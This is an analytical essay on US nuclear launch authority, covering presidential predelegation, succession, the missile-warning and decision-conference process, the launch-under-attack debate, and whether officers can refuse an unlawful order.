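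For decades the public was wrong about who could start a nuclear war, and so were people who might have been expected to know. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told a House committee in 1976 that air-defence commanders had received advance authority, but he had "serious doubt" about the wider Eisenhower delegations. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof of those delegations in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The secrecy was odd because, as Ellsberg points out, predelegation can deter an attack on Washington only if the enemy knows about it.

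Predelegation still required a human decision, since the weapons would not be used unless a commander decided to use them, but that human was no longer the elected president. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which refers only to "human control", would have allowed everything in Eisenhower's instructions. Those instructions would not have been consistent with General Gebara's promise that the president would make the decision, at least if the president has to decide at the time.

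CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a 2025 study of how each president dealt with nuclear command, suggests that it might matter which human decides. Most presidents were horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war, and they tried to avoid nuclear use even when they made nuclear threats. Commanders may have felt the same, and none of them ever used the authority they had. But a commander under attack knows mainly his own part of the war and has the job of protecting his forces, while a president has other things to weigh and has to answer to voters.

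### The Furtherance orders

By 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. President Johnson approved an updated set that March, on the understanding that they were "basically the same as those approved by President Eisenhower". Almost all of the 1964 text is still secret. Most of what is known about the orders comes from a few lines in the notes of an October 1968 meeting, available from the National Security Archive as *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968).

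Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, reminded Johnson that the orders were for a case in which the president "has been killed or cannot be found". If the United States came under attack in those circumstances, the orders required "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, concludes that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which of the two countries was responsible. Another document from the Johnson years, reported by the History News Network, describes a US response to a surprise Soviet attack that would have hit the entire Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia. One official estimate of the deaths from the general war plan of the early 1960s was 108 million in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China.

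Clifford proposed three changes. Commanders could retaliate against one country without attacking the other, and could give a limited response to a small or accidental attack. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also have a second document, a guide to US agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." All the chiefs present agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

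It is unclear how automatic the old orders were. Eisenhower's instructions permitted commanders to use nuclear weapons, while Clifford talked as if the Johnson-era orders required it. Yet Johnson believed the two sets of orders were basically the same. Either the wording had become stricter over the years, or Clifford was summarising loosely. Burr writes "automatic" in one place and "nearly automatic" in another, and could not settle basic questions such as which war plan had required a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

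If Clifford's summary was accurate, commanders would have had to determine only whether there had been an attack and whether the president was dead or missing. If both were true, the orders already specified the response. Commanders were not supposed to consider whether China was involved, whether the attack was a mistake, or what a full strike would achieve.

People would still have had to send the order and launch the missiles. In that sense, humans were in the loop throughout, unlike with a machine that launches by itself, and in a real crisis someone might have hesitated or refused. But the orders did not rely on anyone's judgment about whether to strike, because a president had already made that choice without being able to know what would cause the attack. NSC-30 had warned against deciding in advance like this in 1948.

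Bundy objected in 1961 that predelegation, which authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, left them too much to decide. By 1968 the orders allowed officers too little discretion, and Johnson made them safer by giving officers more, so that they could choose a smaller war if the president died. The number of people involved in the decision would not show this difference between the old and new orders.

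### How much predelegation is left?

Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser. The public record after that is thin. Burr found nothing to show whether President Nixon changed the orders. Ellsberg had heard that Nixon renewed the advance authority with modifications.

Knight-Boyle concludes that later presidents cut back predelegation until none was left. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told her in 2025 that officials had gradually come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Predelegation also became less necessary because better warning gave a president more time and better communications made an order more likely to get through. Forces became quicker to respond, too. In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 it had cut that to two hours.

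The last formal authority she identifies belonged to the commander of NORAD. From the 1960s, the commander could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. The authority reportedly ended in 1992.

Submarine crews did not have permission to launch on their own, but for most of the Cold War they had the ability, because their missiles did not need a code from outside the boat. A president can withdraw permission with a signature, but that does not remove a crew's physical ability to launch. Knight-Boyle writes that the Department of Defense finished fitting coded locks to the submarine missile force in 1997, but her source for that date is the department's annual report of February 1995, which can only have announced a plan.

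Other accounts of how predelegation ended differ somewhat from hers. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading researcher on nuclear command, wrote in 2020 that President Clinton and his defense secretary had "quietly rolled back" predelegation around 1993 but had left the launch codes spread around the military. In 1998 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that some elements of it survived. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, they kept parts secret, apparently because the Pentagon objected that those passages related to war plans still in effect. In 2012 Burr wrote that whether predelegation survived in any form was "not a matter of public record".

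Kehler's statement is the best evidence that predelegation has ended, since he commanded the forces concerned until 2013. The official texts are weaker evidence than they look, because a president who gives permission in advance has still authorised the use of the weapons. The sentence "Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons" could therefore be true even if commanders held letters like Eisenhower's. NSC-30 had reserved the decision to the president in 1948, and Eisenhower's lawyers and generals evidently did not think it prevented predelegation. Ruling out predelegation would require a statement that the president must decide at the time, for the particular strike. Neither the 2020 doctrine nor the 2024 summary contains one.

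### If the president dies in an attack

Predelegation was one way to provide for the death of a president, but the ordinary legal method is succession. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, which is still in force, the vice president comes first, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party), and the members of the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Whoever takes over the president's powers also gets nuclear authority, so it needs no separate rule.

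Identifying and reaching a successor might be difficult during an attack. The surviving officers would have to find out who was alive, who ranked highest on the list, and how to contact that person, possibly with more missiles on the way. The successor might also know almost nothing about the job. Brent Scowcroft, who served two presidents as national security adviser, said in 1981 that apart from the secretaries of state and defense, the potential successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command.

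In practice, officials have not always followed the legal order of succession. In March 1964, four months after Kennedy's assassination, Johnson discussed Furtherance with the Joint Chiefs. An aide's handwritten notes, which Burr published, record that if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president was in charge, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson became president, so by law the speaker of the House was next in line, not Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. The men in the room seem to have assumed that nuclear authority would follow the military chain of command, which runs through the secretary of defense, rather than the line of succession set by Congress.

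A president can also be alive but unable to act. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with his nuclear code card still in the trousers. The FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. Reagan had also been separated from the military aide who stays near the president so that he can order a nuclear strike, and for the hours he was in surgery, the only person with authority to give that order could not have done so.

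The law names nobody to become president if everyone in the line of succession, down to the last cabinet member, dies. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons* (Legere and Corson, 1969), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, found that Congress had noticed this gap several times and never closed it. In 1946 James Trimble, a congressman from Arkansas, proposed that the highest-ranking surviving officers choose an interim civilian president, who would call the state governors together to elect a president from among themselves. The House did not take up the proposal. The following year Senator Alexander Wiley tried to add the most senior military officers to the end of the line of succession. Senator Kenneth Wherry, who was steering the bill, agreed with the idea but thought it unnecessary. He said that if an attack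 wiped out the civil government, there would be a military one, and the highest-ranking officer would take over anyway. Wiley's amendment failed.

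## What happens between a missile warning and the president's decision?

Even a president who is alive and reachable depends on machines and little-known officers to learn that there is a decision to make. The Department of Defense publishes an outline of how a warning is assessed, but no timetable. Most public information about the calls that follow comes from former officials, and the timings come from researchers outside government.

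### From a heat plume to a judgement

The Department of Defense divides the work into four stages: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first four to seven minutes of its flight. Blair (2019) estimates in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* that infrared satellites detect the plume about a minute after launch. The satellites send their data to ground stations, which immediately pass it to NORAD, STRATCOM and the command center in the Pentagon. Nobody has to approve these steps. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current launch detection and tracking technology as semi-automated.

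During correlation, the warning system merges data from satellites, radars and sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and staff interpret it alongside intelligence about anything else that looks hostile. The official description does not make clear how much of this computers do, and it names nobody who must approve the result. Human interpretation is nonetheless the first safeguard against false alarms listed in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out for the Pentagon. Analysts estimate the size of the attack and consider whether the international situation makes one likely. Considering the international situation helps to expose a false alarm in quiet times, but would make it easier to believe during a war or a crisis with Russia.

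At the warning stage, staff must decide whether to trust their automated displays. Blair writes that the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America within four minutes of launch. That gives them about three minutes from the first detection.

The assessment stage is the only one for which the official text names the person who has to judge. For an attack on North America, that person is the commander of NORAD. The commander of STRATCOM validates missile warnings for the rest of the world and assesses possible attacks on American and allied satellites. The text does not provide for assessment by machine alone, so on paper these commanders are in the loop. But in Blair's timeline they first hear of the threat four minutes after launch and may be speaking to the president within another five minutes, so they have to judge quickly,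 from evidence that sensors and staff have already sorted.

### Why the system uses two kinds of sensor

Officials call the requirement for two independent sources "dual phenomenology". An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's burning engine. A radar bounces radio waves off the missile itself, so it can track the missile after the engine stops. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to produce a radar echo along a missile's path at the same time.

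Requiring two types of sensor to agree makes a false alarm much less likely if their errors are independent. For example, if each type wrongly indicated an attack on one day in a thousand (an invented figure), both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. The calculation fails if the errors share a cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both sensors. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in that part of the system, the first from a test scenario and the second from a faulty chip. Chambers and colleagues warn that a hacker could also insert false data.

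The other weakness is that the president could hear the options for a nuclear strike before radar has detected a missile, when the only evidence of an attack is infrared. The United States has five large warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They have a range of about 3,000 miles and would pick up an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes into its flight, according to Knight-Boyle. In Blair's account, STRATCOM's commander briefs the president between the ninth and tenth minutes.

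It is unclear whether the rules allow a president to order a launch before the radars have reported. Chambers and colleagues write that a signal must satisfy the two-sensor test before officials assess it as a viable threat. The Department of Defense says, more loosely, that two sources "help clarify the operational situation". Knight-Boyle thinks a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars had reported. These accounts are compatible if the two-sensor test applies to the formal assessment but does not delay the call to the president, though no public document confirms this.

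Even when a warning is correct, neither type of sensor can show whether the missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The target of a hypersonic glide vehicle is hard to predict because the vehicle manoeuvres after separating from its rocket. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast might escape detection altogether.

### The emergency conference

Warnings normally reach the president through a series of calls. General Kehler, the former head of STRATCOM, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up". Officers first try to confirm what the sensors detected, then bring in more senior people, and add the president only if necessary. Any senior official may convene a conference, and many end without the president joining because the participants establish that the warning was false.

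A sudden, massive attack would not leave time for this. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former senior planner on the Joint Staff, expect either STRATCOM's commander or the officer running the Pentagon's command center to bring in the president immediately. Weaver says the command center would call the White House Military Office, which would find the president and connect a secure line. Blair thought the first contact might be less formal, perhaps a call from STRATCOM's commander to the president's mobile phone. Weaver's version is better evidence of the official procedure, but an officer who could not get through that way might well try the president's mobile.

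The secretary of defense, the secretary of state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and regional commanders may join this emergency conference. They have to reach a secure line in time, and Blair writes that some have failed in both exercises and real events. Those who join listen unless the president asks for their views. The president may be moving to a bunker under the White House or talking from an aircraft or a car.

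STRATCOM's commander usually does most of the talking. In Blair's account, the commander describes the threat, sets out the options and their consequences (mainly the number of civilians they would kill in Russia) and recommends one, all in about a minute. NORAD's commander may describe the threat instead. The Department of Defense envisions a fuller briefing that would also cover the chances of achieving US objectives and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of a strike. Such a briefing is plausible in a crisis lasting days, but nobody could deliver it in a minute.

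A president may have few visual aids when deciding how to respond to a missile warning. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues expected that in the most urgent cases officers would describe the situation by voice or video, without the visual aids that presidents get when a hurricane approaches. The Air Force was developing a display tool, which would need reliable data and have to work wherever the president was. Such a tool could help a president understand an attack faster, but it would also add a layer of software between the sensors and the president's judgement.

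Lack of practice is another weakness. Duty officers rehearse these procedures routinely, but Chambers and colleagues found that senior advisers had generally paid little attention to their own part since the Cold War. A secretary of state could hear the specialised vocabulary of a nuclear conference for the first time during an attack.

The emergency conference becomes a decision conference when the president wants to discuss nuclear strike options. The deputy director of operations on duty at the Pentagon's command center starts and manages it. The main question shifts from whether the attack is real to how to respond, though evidence may still be coming in. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman takes part to help authenticate the president's order and to ensure that the president is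 "fully informed".

### The options and where they come from

Planners prepare the options for a large nuclear strike well before any missiles are in the air, in a process that begins with secret guidance from the president. A new president can keep a predecessor's guidance or replace it. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department draft any replacement together. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the guidance amounts to the president saying, "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things."

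The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn these aims into more detailed instructions. STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate and vet targets. Engineers model how each target would respond to nuclear explosions of different sizes and express the result as a "vulnerability number", which the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps in a database. Planners use these numbers to match weapons to targets, choose aim points and arrange the timing.

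They judge each pairing by its damage expectancy, the probability that a weapon will arrive and do the required damage. The Department of Defense gives the formulas:

- probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences
- damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy strike before it can be launched. In an example with invented numbers, a missile is 90% reliable, faces no defences, and has a 90% chance of destroying its target if it gets there. If it is certain to survive until launch, its damage expectancy, the overall chance that it destroys its target, is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.9, or 81%. If an enemy attack leaves it only a 20% chance of surviving, the figure falls to 16%. This drop shows why planners might want to launch a silo-based missile before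 an attack arrives.

Lawyers take part throughout, checking that the options comply with the international law of armed conflict, including its principles of necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians) and proportionality. President Biden's 2024 guidance required all nuclear plans to comply with this law. Lawyers who clear an option in peacetime cannot know the circumstances in which a president might choose it, so their review does not settle whether a particular strike would be lawful.

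The finished options go into the "Black Book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the football. The book was once a heavy set of war plans. After President Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision, officials reduced it to a simpler list, which a military aide to President Clinton later compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The shorter list is easier to use under pressure but leaves out more of the planners' assumptions.

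STRATCOM keeps the options up to date. Weaver explained that if Russia dismantles some missile silos, planners remove them from the planned strike, and if Russia builds new ones, planners may add them.

A president may also reject every option in the book and ask for a new one, which officials call adaptive planning. According to people who have done it, STRATCOM can design a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but could not design one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives in a crisis. Lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the secretary of defense's office still review the new plan, but they do it faster. When Kehler commanded STRATCOM, he occasionally gave his staff a scenario that no guidance covered, to get them used to surprise. A president who had only minutes would almost certainly have to choose an option from the book or wait.

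### Where "less than ten minutes" comes from

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Blair gives the most detailed public breakdown of that half hour. He assumes the president wants to launch the American land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and staff report their confidence | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and dial in advisers | 5 |
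| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 1 |
| The president gives the order, and the command center authenticates, encodes and sends it | 3 |
| Crews check the message and prepare the missiles | 2 |
| The missiles leave their silos | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** |

Subtracting 20 minutes from 30 leaves the president ten minutes to decide. Blair expects the first warheads to land after 27 to 30 minutes. If they land after 27, the president has seven minutes, which is the time Blair's timeline allows for deliberation. These figures fit the usual estimates. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that the president would have at most ten minutes, and the Congressional Research Service attributes a figure of less than ten to "some analysts".

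The table omits the radars because they work while the president is already being briefed or deciding what to do. According to Blair, they would confirm the attack between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. A president who waited until the fifteenth minute for confirmation would have two minutes left to decide if the warheads were due after 27 minutes, and five if they were due after 30. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows for the time needed to rule out a false alarm and estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best.

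Some of the other entries could easily change. The five minutes for finding the president is a guess, since the president might be at a desk or asleep. The president could use part of the five minutes allotted for missiles to leave their silos to deliberate, if willing to lose some of those missiles. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the incoming missile's flight time sets the limit.

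The biggest assumption behind the deadline is that the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already landing, and bombers attack hours later, so neither has to attack before the incoming missiles land. The deadline disappears if the president is prepared to lose the land-based missiles.

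A missile launched from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. The steps in the table take 20 minutes, five too many even if the president decided instantly. Suppose instead that officers reach the president in one minute rather than five, that he takes half a minute to give the order and prove his identity, and that the command center sends the order one minute later. The total falls to 14.5 minutes, which leaves him 30 seconds to decide.

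Such an attack might be aimed at the national leadership rather than the silos. Chambers and colleagues worry most about this kind of strike when they consider decision time. The land-based missiles might still be intact after 15 minutes, but the president might be dead or unable to reach them. Extra warning would then be most useful for moving the president to safety, so that the decision could wait.

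### The dispute over launch under attack

Launch under attack means launching after sensors report incoming missiles and before most of them land. Blair preferred "launch on warning", which emphasizes that the president would be acting on sensor data. Chambers and colleagues use "employ before destruction" to avoid the associations of both terms.

Critics think the option to launch on warning puts a president under pressure that no procedure can remove. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, worries that officials could push a president into retaliating in haste. President Reagan, who thought he might have only six minutes to decide, also worried about haste. "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" he wrote in his memoirs. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, proposed removing both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons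 from the president's options, and relying on retaliation after an attack. The president would then have to wait for better information, and if the alarm was false, the absence of any explosions would soon prove it.

Defenders answer that a president can already wait. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases with enough warning. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure to launch would be high only if Russia attempted a massive strike on US nuclear forces that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also point out that officers identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons.

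They want to keep the option because Russia cannot be confident of destroying the land-based missiles in their silos if a president might launch them first, and cannot be sure how a president with minutes to decide will react. They also agree with the finding of a 2010 government review that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis worse, because an enemy might attack before the United States had put them back on alert.

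These arguments are in some tension, because the safer it is to wait, the less the United States gains from being able to launch early. That leaves the doubt this ability creates in Russian minds, which may be valuable but is almost impossible to measure. The land-based missiles also force an attacker to aim at hundreds of separate targets, but they would do that even if the president had promised never to launch them on warning.

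The claim that a president can always wait also assumes that, besides the submarines, someone with the authority to order retaliation will survive and the order will get through. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who doubted this might feel pressure to launch early. They recommend a more resilient command system, as Blair did, but the two sides disagree about whether to keep the option to launch early once the system is strong enough to do without it.

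The president is legally free to wait, but waiting may not feel like a real choice. According to Chambers and colleagues, officials have rewritten the conference scripts to make them more conversational and less "interrogative". The change is sensible, and it suggests that the earlier calls sounded rather like a demand for an answer. The study recommends that the procedure not push a president towards any decision, including one to use nuclear weapons.

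The official position is close to the defenders' view. In its 2024 summary of President Biden's guidance, the Department of Defense says the United States can launch during a nuclear attack but does not rely on doing so to respond credibly. The guidance directs the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. It also keeps the land-based missiles on daily alert, which preserves that option.

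The Trump administration may replace that guidance. In August 2026 the Pentagon was drafting a new nuclear strategy with more emphasis on tactical weapons, according to an NBC News report relayed in *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026). Elbridge Colby, who leads the work, considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (Gulf News, 2026). He has told the Senate that the Pentagon is "increasing" the president's nuclear options, in testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026).

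Chambers and colleagues also think the United States is most likely to consider a quick nuclear strike after an enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war. They expect that pressure would build over hours or days, with no fixed deadline. The president would have time to question the evidence, consult allies and ask for an option that was not in the book.

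## Can advisers, officers or Congress stop an order?

According to the Congressional Research Service, a president who has days to think about using nuclear weapons can ask many people for advice, but none of them has to agree, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. Officials who want to reassure the public usually point to the duty of military officers to refuse an unlawful order.

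How much room anyone has to object to an order depends on who starts the conversation. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 14 November 2017, Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguished between cases in which the military wakes the president and cases in which the president wakes the military (the transcript is *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August, and Senator Chris Murphy told the witnesses that senators feared he might order a strike wildly out of step with the national interest. The hearing was the first on the subject by a foreign affairs committee in either chamber since 1976.

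When sensors report incoming missiles, the military wakes the president. By then, officers have judged the warning credible and are offering prepared options, so Feaver considered them to be cooperating already, before the president gives an order. Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president chose. General Kehler, the former head of STRATCOM, agreed with a senator that a president has almost absolute authority when an attack is imminent, but he could imagine telling a president to wait even then.

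If the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, he initiates the contact with the military. No incoming missile limits the time to decide, and Feaver expected that the president would need help from many people, whose questions would slow the process. Kehler told Knight-Boyle how he would have handled such a call. He would have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons, and considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. If they were not, he would have told the president that he needed more information, rather than refusing.

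Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that a president cannot start a nuclear war on a whim. He was less confident about a president who became erratic during a war. Officers would then have an obvious reason to discuss nuclear options, and the president's lawyers would find a strike easier to justify.

### Advice without a veto

On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) told Congress he had said to her that the president is the sole launch authority "but he doesn't launch them alone", and that there was no chance of an illegal launch.

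Milley's memorandum distinguishes the chain of command from the chain of communication. The chain of command consists of the people who can give orders, and by law the chairman is not one of them. But presidential and departmental directives put him in the chain of communication, which carries advice to the president and the president's instructions to the commanders. He can therefore inform, question and warn the president, but he cannot countermand an order.

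Milley also wrote that the rules require a decision conference. He listed the secretary of defense, the chairman and legal counsel among the main participants, and wrote that one purpose of the call is "to discuss legality and proportionality". The Congressional Research Service writes only that the president can seek advice. They may both be right, since the rules could require the conference without requiring the participants to agree. The public cannot tell what officers should do if a president refuses to wait for the lawyers, because the ten volumes of emergency procedures that Milley cited are secret. A president can also change the directives, and the rule that communications with commanders go through the chairman applies "unless otherwise directed".

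Sources disagree on whether the secretary of defense is in the nuclear chain of command. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told the senators that the chain runs from the president to the secretary and then to the commander of STRATCOM. According to PBS's *Why Milley secretly secured nuclear codes, called China*, the secretary is not in the chain for a nuclear launch. The statute McKeon cited allows a president to direct otherwise, so a secret directive could explain the difference. If PBS is right, the secretary is only an adviser, and a launch could go ahead without him.

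### The legality argument

The case for relying on the officers has three steps:

1. Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones.
2. The law of armed conflict applies to nuclear orders, so some nuclear orders would be unlawful.
3. Officers can therefore refuse an unlawful order to use nuclear weapons.

Military law supports refusing an illegal order. Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that service members must follow legal orders from the proper authority and are "equally bound to question (and ultimately refuse) illegal orders". In practice the duty to obey is stronger, because officers start by presuming that an order from the proper authority is lawful. According to Knight-Boyle, disobeying a lawful order carries a penalty of up to five years' confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime. An officer who refuses a nuclear order therefore risks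 their career, and possibly their life, if the order is later judged lawful.

Past cases offer little evidence of how officers would behave. After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler for cases from the previous 50 years in which American officers had refused an order they considered unlawful. Kehler cited none. He wrote that he knew of no case in which anyone had intentionally given officers an unlawful order, but knew of many in which lawyers had raised and settled doubts before an order went out.

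The second step accurately states US policy. Kehler testified that necessity, distinction and proportionality apply to nuclear weapons as they do to every other weapon. It is much harder to say which orders would violate these principles. Senator Todd Young asked whether an order was unlawful only if no reasonable person could think it proportionate, or whether another standard applied. McKeon knew of no strict standard and noted that such cases seldom reach a court. Kehler could not describe a standard offhand.

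The law may permit even a strike that kills millions of civilians. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing seven million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones. The president would have to show a lawyer that the strike would have that effect, but in a crisis the evidence would be a forecast of what Russia was about to do, and officers would find it hard to prove the forecast wrong.

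The legal review of prepared options also makes refusal harder. Lawyers have already cleared every option in the president's book, so an officer who objects has to argue that a lawful plan has become unlawful in the present circumstances. Booker asked whether lawyers would look again if a president picked one of these options. Kehler thought more legal discussion would be appropriate if the situation was "completely different" from those the planners had considered. That standard leaves out the many situations that are only somewhat different, even though such differences can determine whether a strike is proportionate.

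A first strike might also be unlawful because the president had no authority to start the war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and McKeon argued that the president would need its approval for a preventive attack on North Korea. He did not think that North Korea's mere possession of a nuclear weapon amounted to an imminent attack. Feaver, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, replied that existing UN resolutions and the Korean War, which an armistice had halted but not formally ended, might already provide some authority. Kehler thought senators should "hammer out" such constitutional questions and then tell the military the answer. They have not done so, and a commander who thinks a strike is proportionate but unauthorised therefore has little legal basis for refusing it.

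The third step is that officers can refuse, but it leaves open what happens next. Kehler believed that the legal judgement fell to him as commander of STRATCOM, and that he could disobey an illegal order from the president. Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen after a commander said he was not ready to proceed. Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon supposed that the president would tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to act, and then replace one or the other if the commander still resisted. He called this "a real constitutional crisis". A refusal would delay a launch, but perhaps only until the president found an officer willing to carry out the order.

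General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, sounded more relaxed four days later at the Halifax International Security Forum (2017). He said that if he told the president an order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would "come up with options". The Congressional Research Service also expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal. Most disagreements would probably end this way. But Hyten's account depends on the president accepting the general's view of the law, and even then a strike would go ahead in a different form.

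It also offers no protection against an order that is lawful but disastrous. The Intercept raised this objection in the headline of *U.S. Generals Might Stop Trump From an Illegal Nuclear Strike* (2017), asking who would save the public from a legal one.

Senators disagreed about whether officers should act as a check. Marco Rubio worried about "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. Jim Risch, addressing the North Koreans he expected to study the transcript, said lawyers arguing about proportionality would not delay a president's decision. Ed Markey wanted a stronger check than the generals could provide, because the president had hired most of the people who would have to resist him.

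### What a launch crew can know

Kehler, who spent part of his early career in an underground missile launch center, told the committee that he had "no way to know" then whether a target he might have to strike was legal, and had relied on his superiors to find out. McKeon thought the system was deliberately designed so that the secretary and the four-star generals make that decision, not a 23-year-old lieutenant. The launch message gives a crew a plan, a time and codes, but no reasons, so the crew cannot tell from it whether the president is answering an attack or starting a war.

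In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, where he won the Distinguished Flying Cross, and was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He assumed that there were checks on the president's decision and wanted to know what they were.

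The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he could not get an answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed, and at the board of inquiry the Air Force argued that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether it is lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

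Hering and the Air Force disagreed about whether he would have turned the key. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had always attached his own conditions to obeying a launch order. Hering insisted that he had always been willing to obey, but that without an answer to his question about the president's judgement, he would have done so with a troubled conscience. The question was reasonable, but the Air Force had a practical reason for not wanting crews to pursue it, because missiles would be a poor deterrent if each crew had to be satisfied about the president's judgement before launching.

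Kehler's 2017 testimony was consistent with the Air Force's position in Hering's case. He wrote that crews must have "complete confidence" that their superiors have applied the highest legal standards at every stage, from the choice of targets to the president's command. The crews have to take this on trust. Even if some of them refused, a launch might still go ahead, because the system does not need every crew to take part.

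### Two attempts to go outside the rules

On two occasions, senior officials reportedly tried to add a check of their own. Knight-Boyle writes that in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's erratic behaviour, told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if the president gave a nuclear order. She cites Schlesinger's 2014 New York Times obituary, but no document from 1974. The story is plausible, but the evidence is thin and does not show whether officers would have complied.

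A meeting that Milley held with senior officers in January 2021 is better documented, but the accounts conflict. Milley wrote that he called a short meeting after Pelosi's phone call to "refresh on these procedures", and that he told the acting secretary of defense about the call immediately. He denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. PBS described the meeting as a routine quarterly check-in that was already scheduled. A defense official confirmed to PBS that Milley told the participants to call him about any nuclear order, and Milley reportedly had them confirm that they would. PBS said that this is technically not the process.

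The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* repeats words that the New York Times attributed to Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff: "No matter what you're told, you do the procedure," and "I'm part of that procedure." A document from the office of Rep. Cline, a Republican, alleges that Milley had set up "a parallel chain of command". Trachtenberg (2021), in *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, raised the more measured concern that people would take Milley's words to mean that no launch could go ahead without the chairman, whose role is only advisory. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, found that Defense Department guidelines do include the chairman in the discussion before a decision.

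Milley was within his role if he was reminding officers to bring him into the call, but not if he meant that they should hold back a valid order until he joined, since he had no power to block one. "No matter what you're told" comes close to the second meaning if it covers instructions from the president, who may direct that communications bypass the chairman. The public record does not show which he meant.

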